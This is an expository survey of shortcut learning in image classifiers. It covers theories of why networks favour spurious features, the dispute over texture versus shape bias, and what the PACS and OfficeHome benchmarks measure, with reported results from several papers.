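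Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measured availability in ordinary datasets by how closely a set of labels matches the patterns that a network learns fastest. In Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs, shortcut labels matched those patterns better than the true labels did. But they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so this does not test whether availability can identify a shortcut in advance.

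### A proof that the shortcut comes first

Much of this theory covers linear models, or networks so wide that they behave almost like linear ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result for an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained together. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

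Each input in their task is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number reveals anything about the label by itself, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a small share λ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. Training then proceeds as follows:

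1. Within a very short time, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's effect on the output.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar percentage rate, but they get a much smaller initial boost, by a factor of about √d. This is probably because the shortcut correlates with the label directly, while the first two numbers do so only in combination. At the end of this stage, the network predicts almost entirely from the shortcut.
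3. The network becomes confident about the common examples, so they contribute less and less to the gradient. The growth of the XOR weights shrinks exponentially with the network's average margin, which is how far its scores lie from zero. The shortcut keeps growing, but slowly.

By the end, accuracy approaches 100% on the common examples and 0% on the rare ones as d increases. By then, the network has seen about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. The third stage is essentially gradient starvation, but without the assumption that the network is nearly linear.

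The proof requires λ, the share of rare examples, to shrink faster than 1/log d, so λ approaches zero as d grows. If λ is fixed instead, the rare examples eventually stop the shortcut from growing. In a simplified model with a single unit, this happens when the margin reaches ln((1−λ)/λ), and the XOR weight then grows at a rate of 2λ(1−λ) × ln((1−λ)/λ). That rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are rare and 0.09 when 1% are, so the true signal recovers less than a quarter as fast at 1%.

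Simulations of the full network also show that it can learn XOR later in training if λ is large enough. Some units then carry XOR while others still carry the shortcut, which LaBonte and Muthukumar take as support for methods that retrain only the final layer.

### Generative classifiers as a test

If networks neglect the stable feature because the shortcut is enough to predict the label, training them on a task that the shortcut alone can't solve should help. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tests this idea. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given an image. A generative classifier instead learns what the images of each class look like, then chooses the class under which a new image is most probable. For example, in photos of birds, a model that learned only the backgrounds would model the images badly, because it also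 has to account for the birds.

They used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, on four image datasets, and a language model on a set of online comments. They trained all the models from scratch, which is probably why ERM did worse on Waterbirds than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. "Shifted" below means the worst group for Waterbirds, the celebrity photographs and the comments; a new hospital for the tissue slides; and the worst region in a later period for the satellite images.

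| Dataset | ERM, ordinary test | ERM, shifted | Generative, ordinary test | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (celebrity photographs) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

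The generative classifier did better on all five shifted tests, but the advantage wasn't always large. On the celebrity photographs, an ordinary classifier trained with balanced classes reached 68.9%, almost the same as the generative one. On the comments, the generative classifier gained in the worst group but lost nearly 11 points on the ordinary test.

Li and colleagues also looked for starvation directly by tracking gradients on the comments. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient from majority examples soon fell close to zero, as the theory predicts. In the generative classifier, it stayed high and rose slightly. The second finding is less informative than it looks, because a generative model can always make an example a little more probable, whichever features it is learning.

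Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, so the size of the diffusion model probably doesn't explain its advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a language model to predict both the text of a comment and its label, with the label last. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, against 35.7% for the same model trained on labels alone. Modelling the whole input therefore helped only when the model also classified by comparing how probable the input was under each class.

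A simpler experiment shows when the approach fails. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a classical generative method, on data with a stable feature, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and many noise features. When the stable feature varied little within each class, the generative method hardly used the shortcut. When they made the stable feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. The generative method seems to favour whichever features are most consistent within a class, so it would probably favour a very consistent shortcut. Diffusion classifiers are also far too slow for most uses at present, because they run the model many times for every class.

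The results fit gradient starvation, but they don't rule out the other explanations. Changing the training objective also removes the bias towards the max-margin classifier, which is the source of geometric skew.

### Where the accounts disagree

Simplicity bias, gradient starvation, statistical skew and the XOR proof all describe a feature that the network learns early and that then slows or prevents the learning of others. Geometric skew doesn't depend on the order of learning, so it should remain even after enough training for statistical skew to fade. Spectral decoupling, a penalty that stops the network from pushing its margins ever higher, may not deal with both kinds of skew. Lim and colleagues proved for linear networks that a strong version of the penalty leads to the same decision boundary as training with squared error, and that this boundary can still favour the shortcut, so the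 pull towards large margins is not the only cause.

The accounts also seem to conflict over linear models. Nagarajan and colleagues show that linear classifiers rely on shortcuts, while Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no availability bias. The logistic regression example partly reconciles these results, because the model relies heavily on the shortcut early in training but would ignore it after unlimited training. The two results also rest on different assumptions. Hermann and colleagues assume that examples of the same class are nearly identical. Lim and colleagues show that a linear network's preference for the larger group's feature disappears under that assumption but returns when examples vary. Photographs of cows vary a great deal, so Hermann and colleagues' result probably has little bearing on them.

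Studies also disagree on whether the network learns the stable feature at all. Networks ignored the complex features entirely in Shah and colleagues' experiments, but learned both features in the XOR simulations with enough rare examples. The share of counterexamples in training may explain much of this difference, since the digit-and-photograph pairs had none.

Most of the proofs also assume that the model receives two useful features as separate inputs. In a photograph, the cow and the grass are both patterns of pixels, and the network has to construct features for each before it can weigh them against each other. If a picture contains more than one shortcut, removing one could leave the network relying on the next most available one. The assumption that the stable feature predicts every label fails when some labels are wrong, as they are in the chest X-ray collections. A network that memorises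 those mistakes needs larger weights, which could make geometric skew worse.

The Waterbirds experiments of Hermann and colleagues suggest that availability matters in real networks despite these simplifications. But the researchers had to alter the pictures and retrain the networks to find out what made the background so available. None of the four accounts provides a way to predict from a new set of photographs whether a network will rely on outline, colour or texture.

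## Texture, colour and drawing style as cues in networks trained on photographs

Researchers can test which cue a trained network follows by showing it pictures in which two cues point to different classes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) did this with shape and texture in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect patterns by passing small filters across a picture. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The claim that image networks recognise objects mainly by texture comes from their results.

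### The cue-conflict test

The first tests removed texture. The networks recognised black silhouettes much less often than people did, and the gap was even larger for drawings of an object's edges. But neither kind of picture looks much like a photograph, so the networks might have failed on them regardless of which cue they normally used. The cue-conflict test was meant to avoid this problem by keeping the images closer to photographs.

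To make the images, the researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also collected 48 textures, three for each category, such as a patch of elephant skin or a mass of bottles. All four of their networks classified every one of these pictures correctly. A style-transfer algorithm, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, then combined them into 1,280 images, including a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of the 16 categories. The score leaves out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category:

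shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Ten people had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, had a shape bias of 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Another ten people who were told to ignore the shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

The shape-bias formula ignores answers that match neither cue, and there can be many. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a ResNet-50 whose answers matched the shape in 11.7% of the images and the texture in 48.4%. That gives a shape bias of 19.5%, but about 40% of the answers matched neither.

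### Training on stylised photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the preference for texture. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the outlines but meant that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this stylised ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%.

What this network learned also worked on ordinary photographs. The right class was among its top five guesses for 82.6% of them, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached only 16.4% on the stylised pictures. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show most outlines. It reached 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet by the same measure, but only 10.0% when they trained and tested it on the stylised version. Small patches are therefore enough to classify most ordinary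 ImageNet pictures, so a network trained on them has little need to learn outlines.

### Why ImageNet networks use texture

Hermann and colleagues tested whether CNNs generally learn texture more easily than shape. They trained networks on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, using either the large letter ("shape") or the small one ("texture") as the label. The networks learned shape at least as accurately as texture. This suggests that the bias towards texture comes from training on ImageNet and not from the design of CNNs.

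One cause of texture bias is random cropping. Ordinary training uses a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, so much of the object's outline is often missing. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4% but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

Altering the training pictures had a similar effect. With random crops, adding noise to half the pictures raised shape bias to 30.7%, distorting their colours raised it to 25.8%, and blurring them raised it to 25.2%. Rotating them by quarter turns made no difference. Combining noise, colour distortion and blur with larger crops and longer training raised shape bias to 62.2% without any stylised pictures.

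The training objective mattered less. A network trained without labels, by matching differently altered copies of the same photograph, had a shape bias of 37.0%. An ordinary network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain the increase. Hermann and colleagues also found a good deal of information about shape in the ordinary networks' hidden layers. A linear classifier using ResNet-50's last convolutional features identified the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 80.9%, compared with 6.25% for random guessing.

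Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, altered the training pictures on a schedule based on how human eyesight develops. Training began with blurred, nearly colourless pictures that contained only the strongest contrasts, and gradually moved to normal ones. The strongest version had a shape bias of 90%, against 34% for an ordinary network trained on the same photographs. A milder version reached 70% and was also about two points more accurate on ordinary photographs, so a higher shape bias doesn't always reduce accuracy. The changes in contrast alone produced a shape bias of 73%, while blur alone produced only 41%.

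### Transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work in which these networks were more shape-biased than CNNs. The design alone may not explain the difference. When Hermann and colleagues replaced the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, the mechanism that transformers use, its shape bias was 20.2%, against 23.2% for the original. However, their version let only nearby positions exchange information, so it does not fully test transformers.

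CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to their captions, has a higher shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues measured about 60% for a large CLIP transformer. They also report from earlier work that training on captions raised shape bias in transformers but not in CNNs. In a smaller experiment, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also found that guidance from language shifted networks from texture towards shape.

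Vision-language models connect an image network to a language model, so people can ask questions about a picture. On multiple-choice questions about the cue-conflict images, the models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested, which are now several generations old, had shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%, averaging 61.6%. Changing the wording of the question moved the shape bias between 49% and 72%, and models were easier to push towards texture than towards shape.

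Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 vision-language models with the image networks inside them. Shape bias differed significantly in four cases: the full model had a stronger bias than its image network in two and a weaker one in two. This only weakly supports their conclusion that combining vision with language makes models favour shape more. Most of the preference for shape therefore seems to come from the image network, which was a version of CLIP in nearly all of these models.

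As of 2024, the only models known to match people's shape bias were generative classifiers. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) mixed generative and ordinary training in one network. Shape bias rose with the share of generative training and reached nearly 70% in the best mixtures.

### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original claim. Their main objection is that images with conflicting cues show which cue a network favours, but not how much it needs each one to recognise an ordinary picture. They also object that the textures include colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer might depend on either, and that texture covers a larger area than shape because it fills the background as well as the object. Finally, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons,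 which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues gives some support to the objection about the background. When they cut textures to an object's outline and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. But the researchers considered these images harder to interpret, because shape and texture were less clearly separated.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary ImageNet photographs. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

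| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. But in the same results, the basic ResNet-50 depended on texture far more than people did. The network lost about 20% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, while people lost about 2%.

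Shuffling disrupts shape, but it also creates false edges where the pieces meet. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from an 8 by 8 shuffle onto unshuffled pictures. The basic ResNet-50 scored 54.0% on these and 6.9% on fully shuffled pictures, so the false edges could account for nearly half of the drop. The drop for the 6 by 6 grid in the table therefore probably overstates how much the network needs local shape.

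Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that the alterations may not be equally destructive. If shuffling removes more of the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog than smoothing does, it will lower accuracy more, whichever cue the network prefers. They measure this information by J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, using a fixed set of features that no network learned. The damage from an alteration is then

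damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) ÷ J(original pictures)

An alteration that halves J therefore has a damage score of 0.5. Jiang and colleagues compared blur, which reduces texture, with warping, which disrupts shape. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

This doesn't fully restore the original claim, because Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as matching the damage. At one pair of settings they had not matched, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy to blur than to warping. Replacing the shuffle may therefore explain much of the reversal. Blur also softens outlines, so some of the accuracy loss it causes could come from losing shape.

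Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, reached a conclusion closer to that of Burgert and colleagues. They found that people often disagreed about the texture in a cue-conflict image. Agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues built a new test with separate pictures for shape and texture, and scored networks by how high they ranked the right class. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original test and 0.49 on the new one, where 0.5 is neutral. But the new test's shape and texture pictures show different classes of object, so the measured preference depends partly on which classes the researchers chose.

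Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a mass of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has its own shape, while Burgert and colleagues might call the same detail local shape. The results are easier to reconcile in terms of scale. CNNs with basic ImageNet training rely on small details much more than people do, whether we call those details texture or local shape, and newer training methods reduce the difference.

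### Whether shape bias improves accuracy under shift

Geirhos and colleagues also concluded that a higher shape bias makes networks more robust, but their results are mixed. They measured errors on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, using a score where lower is better. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7. The network trained only on stylised pictures did slightly worse, scoring 77.3, despite its shape bias of 81%. It handled noise better than the ordinary network but did worse with most kinds of blur and with changes in brightness. Training on ordinary and stylised pictures together reduced the score to 69.3.

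The variety of the training pictures may therefore matter more than shape bias. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mummadi and colleagues as evidence that stylisation can improve robustness for reasons other than shape bias. They also cite 2024 work by Gavrikov and Keuper, in which neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicted how well a network generalised.

The networks of Lu and colleagues are better evidence that shape bias helps. A version with a shape bias of 83% was about twice as accurate as an ordinary network under severe noise, blur and bad weather. The improvement under noise is more informative than the improvement under blur, because training included blur but not noise. *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) likewise reports that early training on shape raised both shape bias and performance on unfamiliar pictures.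 But both methods change much of what a network learns, so neither result shows that shape bias itself caused the improvement.

A high score may not mean that a network recognises shapes well. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes whose parts form a larger, hidden shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 found the hidden shape in 8.7% of the pictures, one trained on stylised pictures in only 14.3%, and Lu and colleagues' strongest network in 36.2%.

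Shape bias can also rise because a network has become worse at recognising texture. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape-bias score as one that names 80% and 20%. In their experiments, storing the weights of trained networks with fewer and fewer bits lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs but raised shape bias on the cue-conflict test.

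The score's relation to ordinary accuracy also depends on which networks researchers compare. Kim and colleagues found that networks with more texture bias were more accurate among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, but less accurate among different network designs trained in the same way. Kalischek, Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*, found that some published methods for reducing texture bias had no statistically significant effect on it.

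### What a sketch leaves for the network to use

A pencil sketch of a cow, the earlier example of a diversity shift, has no colour and almost none of the texture of a cow's hide, so a network that relies on colour and texture has little information for classifying it.

Hermann and colleagues tested their ResNet-50s on sketches of the ImageNet classes. Each row of the table adds one change to the training in the row above.

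| Change to training | Shape bias | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Larger crops | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Colour distortion accounts for most of the improvement on sketches, although it raised shape bias by only about six points. Its share of the improvement may be large partly because it was added first, as the researchers didn't test the other changes on sketches separately. The last two changes raised shape bias by another 13.5 points but didn't improve accuracy on sketches. Even the network with the highest shape bias misclassified about seven sketches in ten.

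Relying more on shape helps networks classify sketches only up to a point. Burgert and colleagues found that removing both texture and colour from images reduced networks' accuracy less than removing shape along with either texture or colour. But a smoothed greyscale photograph still has shading and solid surfaces, while a sketch may show the same object with a few lines. A network can rely on shape in photographs and still fail to recognise a drawing of the same object. Cartoons and paintings usually keep some colour and shading, so a network trained on photographs should classify them more accurately than sketches.

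## PACS and OfficeHome: known objects in unseen styles

PACS and OfficeHome test whether a classifier can recognise familiar kinds of object in a style it wasn't trained on. Nobody built a shortcut into either dataset, so a low score alone doesn't identify the cause of the errors. The network may have relied on a cue that the new style lacks, the pictures may be hard to classify, or their labels may be wrong.

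### The making of PACS

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, built PACS because they considered the existing tests too easy and poorly motivated. Those tests used only photographs. The domains in Office differed mainly in the type of camera, and those in VLCS were four photo collections with different styles of composition. Li and colleagues argue that photographs are plentiful, so someone who needs a classifier for a new kind of photograph can usually collect enough of them. Sketches and particular styles of art are scarcer, so a classifier for them may have to learn from other kinds of picture. Networks also already did well on the older tests. On VLCS, ordinary training on the pooled domains scored 72.0%, compared with 68.6% for the best earlier method designed for domain generalisation.

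PACS is named after its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. It has 9,991 images in the seven classes its sources had in common (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). The photos come from Caltech-256, Sketchy and Google Images; the sketches come from Sketchy and TU-Berlin; and the paintings and cartoons come from Google Images. Every domain has more than 1,500 images, according to *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters* (2023).

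Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that the task is realistic. They point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a few. The objection seems fair for cartoons, since Li and colleagues found theirs with the same search engine they used for some of their photographs, but it is less convincing for rare styles of art.

### Two measures of the shift

Li and colleagues measured how far apart the domains are in two ways. For the first, they ran every image through a network trained on photographs, averaged the features within each domain, and converted each average into a probability distribution. They then compared the distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. With n training domains and m test domains, the shift is

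shift = 1/(m × n) × the sum over all pairs of λᵢ × KL(training domain i ‖ test domain j)

where λᵢ adjusts for the unequal sizes of the training domains. The shift was much larger for PACS than for VLCS. This means that the PACS domains look more different to a network, but not necessarily that the differences affect classification. The measure would also change if one domain simply had more giraffes than another.

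The second, more direct measure is how much accuracy on one domain drops when a network is trained on the other three domains instead of on that domain. The drop averaged 20.2 points for PACS and 10.0 for VLCS.

The cross-domain network was AlexNet, an eight-layer network pretrained on ImageNet. When trained on three pooled PACS domains and tested on the fourth, it scored 87.70% on photographs, 63.30% on art, 63.13% on cartoons and 54.07% on sketches, an average of 67.05%. It probably did best on photographs because it was pretrained on them. Li and colleagues call photographs the least useful domain to test on, since they are abundant.

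AlexNet's pooled scores on PACS and VLCS were five points apart, but the shift accounts for a much larger share of its errors on PACS. AlexNet misclassified 33.0% of PACS images, and the 20.2-point drop accounts for about 61% of those errors. On VLCS, it misclassified 28.0% of images, and the drop accounts for only about 36% of the errors, so most of them would have occurred without any shift.

### OfficeHome

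Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, introduced OfficeHome as a test of domain adaptation, in which the learner also gets unlabelled pictures from the test domain. They considered existing datasets too small for deep networks. The original Office dataset, for example, had 4,110 images in 31 classes. OfficeHome has about 15,500 images (15,588 in DomainBed's version) in 65 classes of everyday object, such as beds, forks and alarm clocks. Its four domains are:

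- Art: paintings, sketches and other artistic depictions, from sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr.
- Clip art: pictures from several clip-art websites.
- Product: pictures from Amazon that show an object without a background.
- Real-world: ordinary photographs, from the same kinds of site as the art.

The team filtered the images by hand for quality, size and content. They originally used the dataset for 12 tasks, each with one domain for training and another for testing. Leave-one-domain-out testing, which trains the network on three domains, came later.

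OfficeHome has 65 classes and four domains, with about 60 images per class in each domain, but some classes have far fewer. The smallest class in art has 15 images, compared with 23 in real-world, 38 in product and 39 in clip art. One image changes the accuracy on the smallest art class by nearly seven percentage points.

### ERM's scores by held-out domain

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ERM on both datasets using a ResNet-50 that had first learned from ImageNet. They chose hyperparameters by training-domain validation.

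| PACS domain held out | Accuracy | OfficeHome domain held out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 97.8% | Real-world | 77.3% |
| Art painting | 88.1% | Product | 76.5% |
| Sketch | 79.1% | Art | 62.7% |
| Cartoon | 77.9% | Clip art | 53.4% |
| Average | 85.7% | Average | 67.5% |

The PACS scores are about 25 points higher than AlexNet's on both sketches and art, although both networks used ordinary training on pooled data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit the larger network, careful tuning and stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures). These changes included altering the colours and turning 10% of the pictures grey, so the network had some training in recognising objects without colour.

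The cartoon and sketch scores here are too close to rank, with standard errors of about one point each. A network trained only on photographs should score higher on cartoons than on sketches, but the network tested on each of these two styles had also trained on the other.

### How much of the error comes from the shift

Judging these scores fairly requires knowing how well a network does when its training data include the held-out domain. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested this with a version of CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions. They trained one model on 80% of the images from all four domains and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained ERM models in the usual way, with one domain held out.

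| | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, test domain held out | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| Trained on all four domains | 97.2% | 86.2% |
| ERM's errors | 14.8% | 25.0% |
| Errors left after training on all domains | 2.8% | 13.8% |
| Share of ERM's errors removed | 81% | 45% |

Most of the error on PACS therefore seems to come from the shift, but more than half of the error on OfficeHome remains even when there is no shift. A perfect domain generalisation method might still score well below 100% on OfficeHome.

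These shares are only rough guides to the ResNet-50 results. The two networks had similar averages on PACS, but the CLIP network scored 7.5 points higher on OfficeHome. The model trained on all domains is not a strict upper limit, since two other training methods reached 88.3% on OfficeHome without seeing the held-out domain. The CLIP network scored 97.0% on PACS before any training on that dataset, so ERM may have damaged a network that was already good at the task, and this damage could account for some of the 81%.

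Teterwak and colleagues give only averages over the domains, but Venkateswara and colleagues offer a rough comparison by domain for OfficeHome. They trained a linear classifier within each domain on features from VGG-F, an older network trained on photographs. The classifiers scored 66.4% on product, 59.7% on real-world, 54.0% on clip art and 45.0% on art. ResNet-50 did better on three of the four domains even when they were held out, so these scores can't be treated as upper limits on its accuracy.

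Art was the hardest domain when there was no shift, but clip art is the hardest when each domain is held out. The shift therefore probably explains more of the error on clip art, while art is difficult even without it. Another experiment by Venkateswara and colleagues supports this. They trained a network on each domain's own labels to retrieve pictures of the same class, and its precision was 0.49 on art and 0.62 on clip art, where 1 is perfect.

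### Wrong labels and hard pictures

Wrong labels could explain some of the errors that remain after training on all domains. Teterwak and colleagues found labeling mistakes in both PACS and OfficeHome. They used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its class name, then checked samples of up to 100 pictures at each level of match. *Confusing Pair Correction Based on Category Prototype for Domain Adaptation* (2024), however, describes OfficeHome as "inherently clean".

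| Match between picture and class name | Wrong labels, PACS | Wrong labels, OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 to 0.05 | no pictures | 100% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 46% | 45% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 5% | 28% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 0% | 12% |

Only 3.05% of pictures in PACS and 0.92% in OfficeHome match this badly, with scores below 0.15, and many of them have correct labels. The sampled rates imply that mislabelled pictures in this range make up at most about 1.4% of PACS. For OfficeHome, the scores that Teterwak and colleagues report suggest that about 9% of pictures fall between 0.15 and 0.21. If 12% of those and all the pictures below 0.15 are mislabelled, the total is about 2% of the dataset. Unless many well-matched pictures also have wrong labels, label errors can explain only a small part of the 13.8% error.

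Hard pictures and classes probably explain more. OfficeHome has separate classes for pens, pencils and markers, for desk lamps and lampshades, and for computers, laptops and monitors. A photograph of a desk could reasonably belong to several of these. Among the poorly matched pictures, the most common classes are marker and toys in OfficeHome and person in PACS.

Teterwak and colleagues also used an automatic system to describe how the poorly matched pictures in each class differ from the others. Among photographs of beds, the poorly matched ones often showed children's decor, which suggests the pictures were of whole bedrooms. Among artistic pictures of pans, the poorly matched ones showed eggs with faces drawn on them. Objects in the poorly matched pictures also tended to be smaller.

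On OfficeHome, poorly matched pictures were difficult even for the model trained on all four domains, which got 61.9% of them right, compared with 88.5% of the well-matched ones. ERM got 42.9% and 78.1% right, respectively. Removing the shift therefore left about two thirds of ERM's errors on the poorly matched pictures. On PACS, the model trained on all domains still got 92.9% of the poorly matched pictures right.

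### A cue that goes missing

The errors that the shift does cause could have the same basic source as those on Colored MNIST, where the network relies on a cue that stops working. The colour in Colored MNIST is still present at test time but is associated with the wrong class, whereas in PACS and OfficeHome the old cue is usually missing. For example, a pencil sketch of a giraffe lacks the pattern of its coat.

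Suppose a network adds up evidence for the correct class and is right whenever the total is positive. On a photograph, shape contributes 1 and surface pattern contributes 2, for a total of 3. On a sketch with no surface pattern, the total falls to 1 and the network is still right. If the pattern pointed to the wrong class, the total would be 1 − 2 = −1, and the network would be wrong. This helps explain why ERM can score 79.1% on sketches, where guessing among seven classes would give 14%, but only 10.0% on the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, where guessing would give 50%.

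Real sketches are more complicated than this example. They may also give weaker evidence of shape, and the network could associate large white areas of the page with a particular class.

There is little direct evidence that particular styles or backgrounds go with particular classes within these domains. The children's decor in the bedroom photographs shows that surroundings can distract a network, but not that it learned to use them as a cue. OfficeHome's product domain is an indirect test, because its pictures have no background. ERM scored 76.5% on it, almost the same as on real-world photographs, so losing the background doesn't seem to cause a large drop in accuracy. It may still lower accuracy somewhat, because product was clearly the easiest domain when Venkateswara and colleagues trained classifiers within each domain.

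The domains also differ in more than style. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) describes four of DomainBed's datasets, including these two, as "simple unions of unrelated datasets with similar labels". This describes PACS better than OfficeHome, which one team collected for a single purpose. But in both datasets, objects of the same class may differ across domains in pose, proportions and viewpoint as well as in colour and texture, as a cartoon horse and a photographed horse may in PACS. We therefore can't tell from a low score on cartoons which of these differences caused the errors.

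### Training on restyled pictures

Changing a picture's style while keeping its object is a better test of whether style matters. Somavarapu, Ma and Kira (2020) did this to the training pictures in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization*. Each picture had a 10% chance of being replaced by a version in another style, with the same label. The styles came from an outside collection of paintings, the other training domains, or other pictures in the same domain.

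The table shows results for a ResNet-18 with sketches held out, using the outside paintings. The last three columns come from cue-conflict images, which combine the shapes of PACS sketches with conflicting textures. For the last two of these columns, the researchers trained a new linear classifier on the network's features to identify either the shape or the texture.

| Changes to the training pictures | Accuracy on sketches | Shape bias | Shape identified from features | Texture identified from features |
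|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 5.2% | 47.0% | 100.0% |
| Crops, flips and colour changes | 71.9% | 8.6% | 52.7% | 99.4% |
| The same, plus painting styles | 78.9% | 29.1% | 59.1% | 99.1% |

Restyling a small share of the pictures raised accuracy on sketches by seven points, although the network still saw no sketches in training. This is good evidence that some of the errors come from relying on colour and texture. Others may have different causes, since about a fifth of the sketches were still misclassified. The larger ResNet-50 scored 79.1% without restyling, so restyling is not the only way to get this result.

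Somavarapu and colleagues report that their method helped most on sketches. For the other domains, though, they compared it only with earlier published methods. Its lead over those methods was small in every domain, at about 2.0 points on sketches, 1.7 on cartoons, 0.9 on art and 0.4 on photographs. On OfficeHome, restyling beat the better of two earlier methods by 3.2 points on average, with its largest lead on clip art. It is hard to say how much of the OfficeHome lead came from restyling without a score for the same network trained on unaltered styles.

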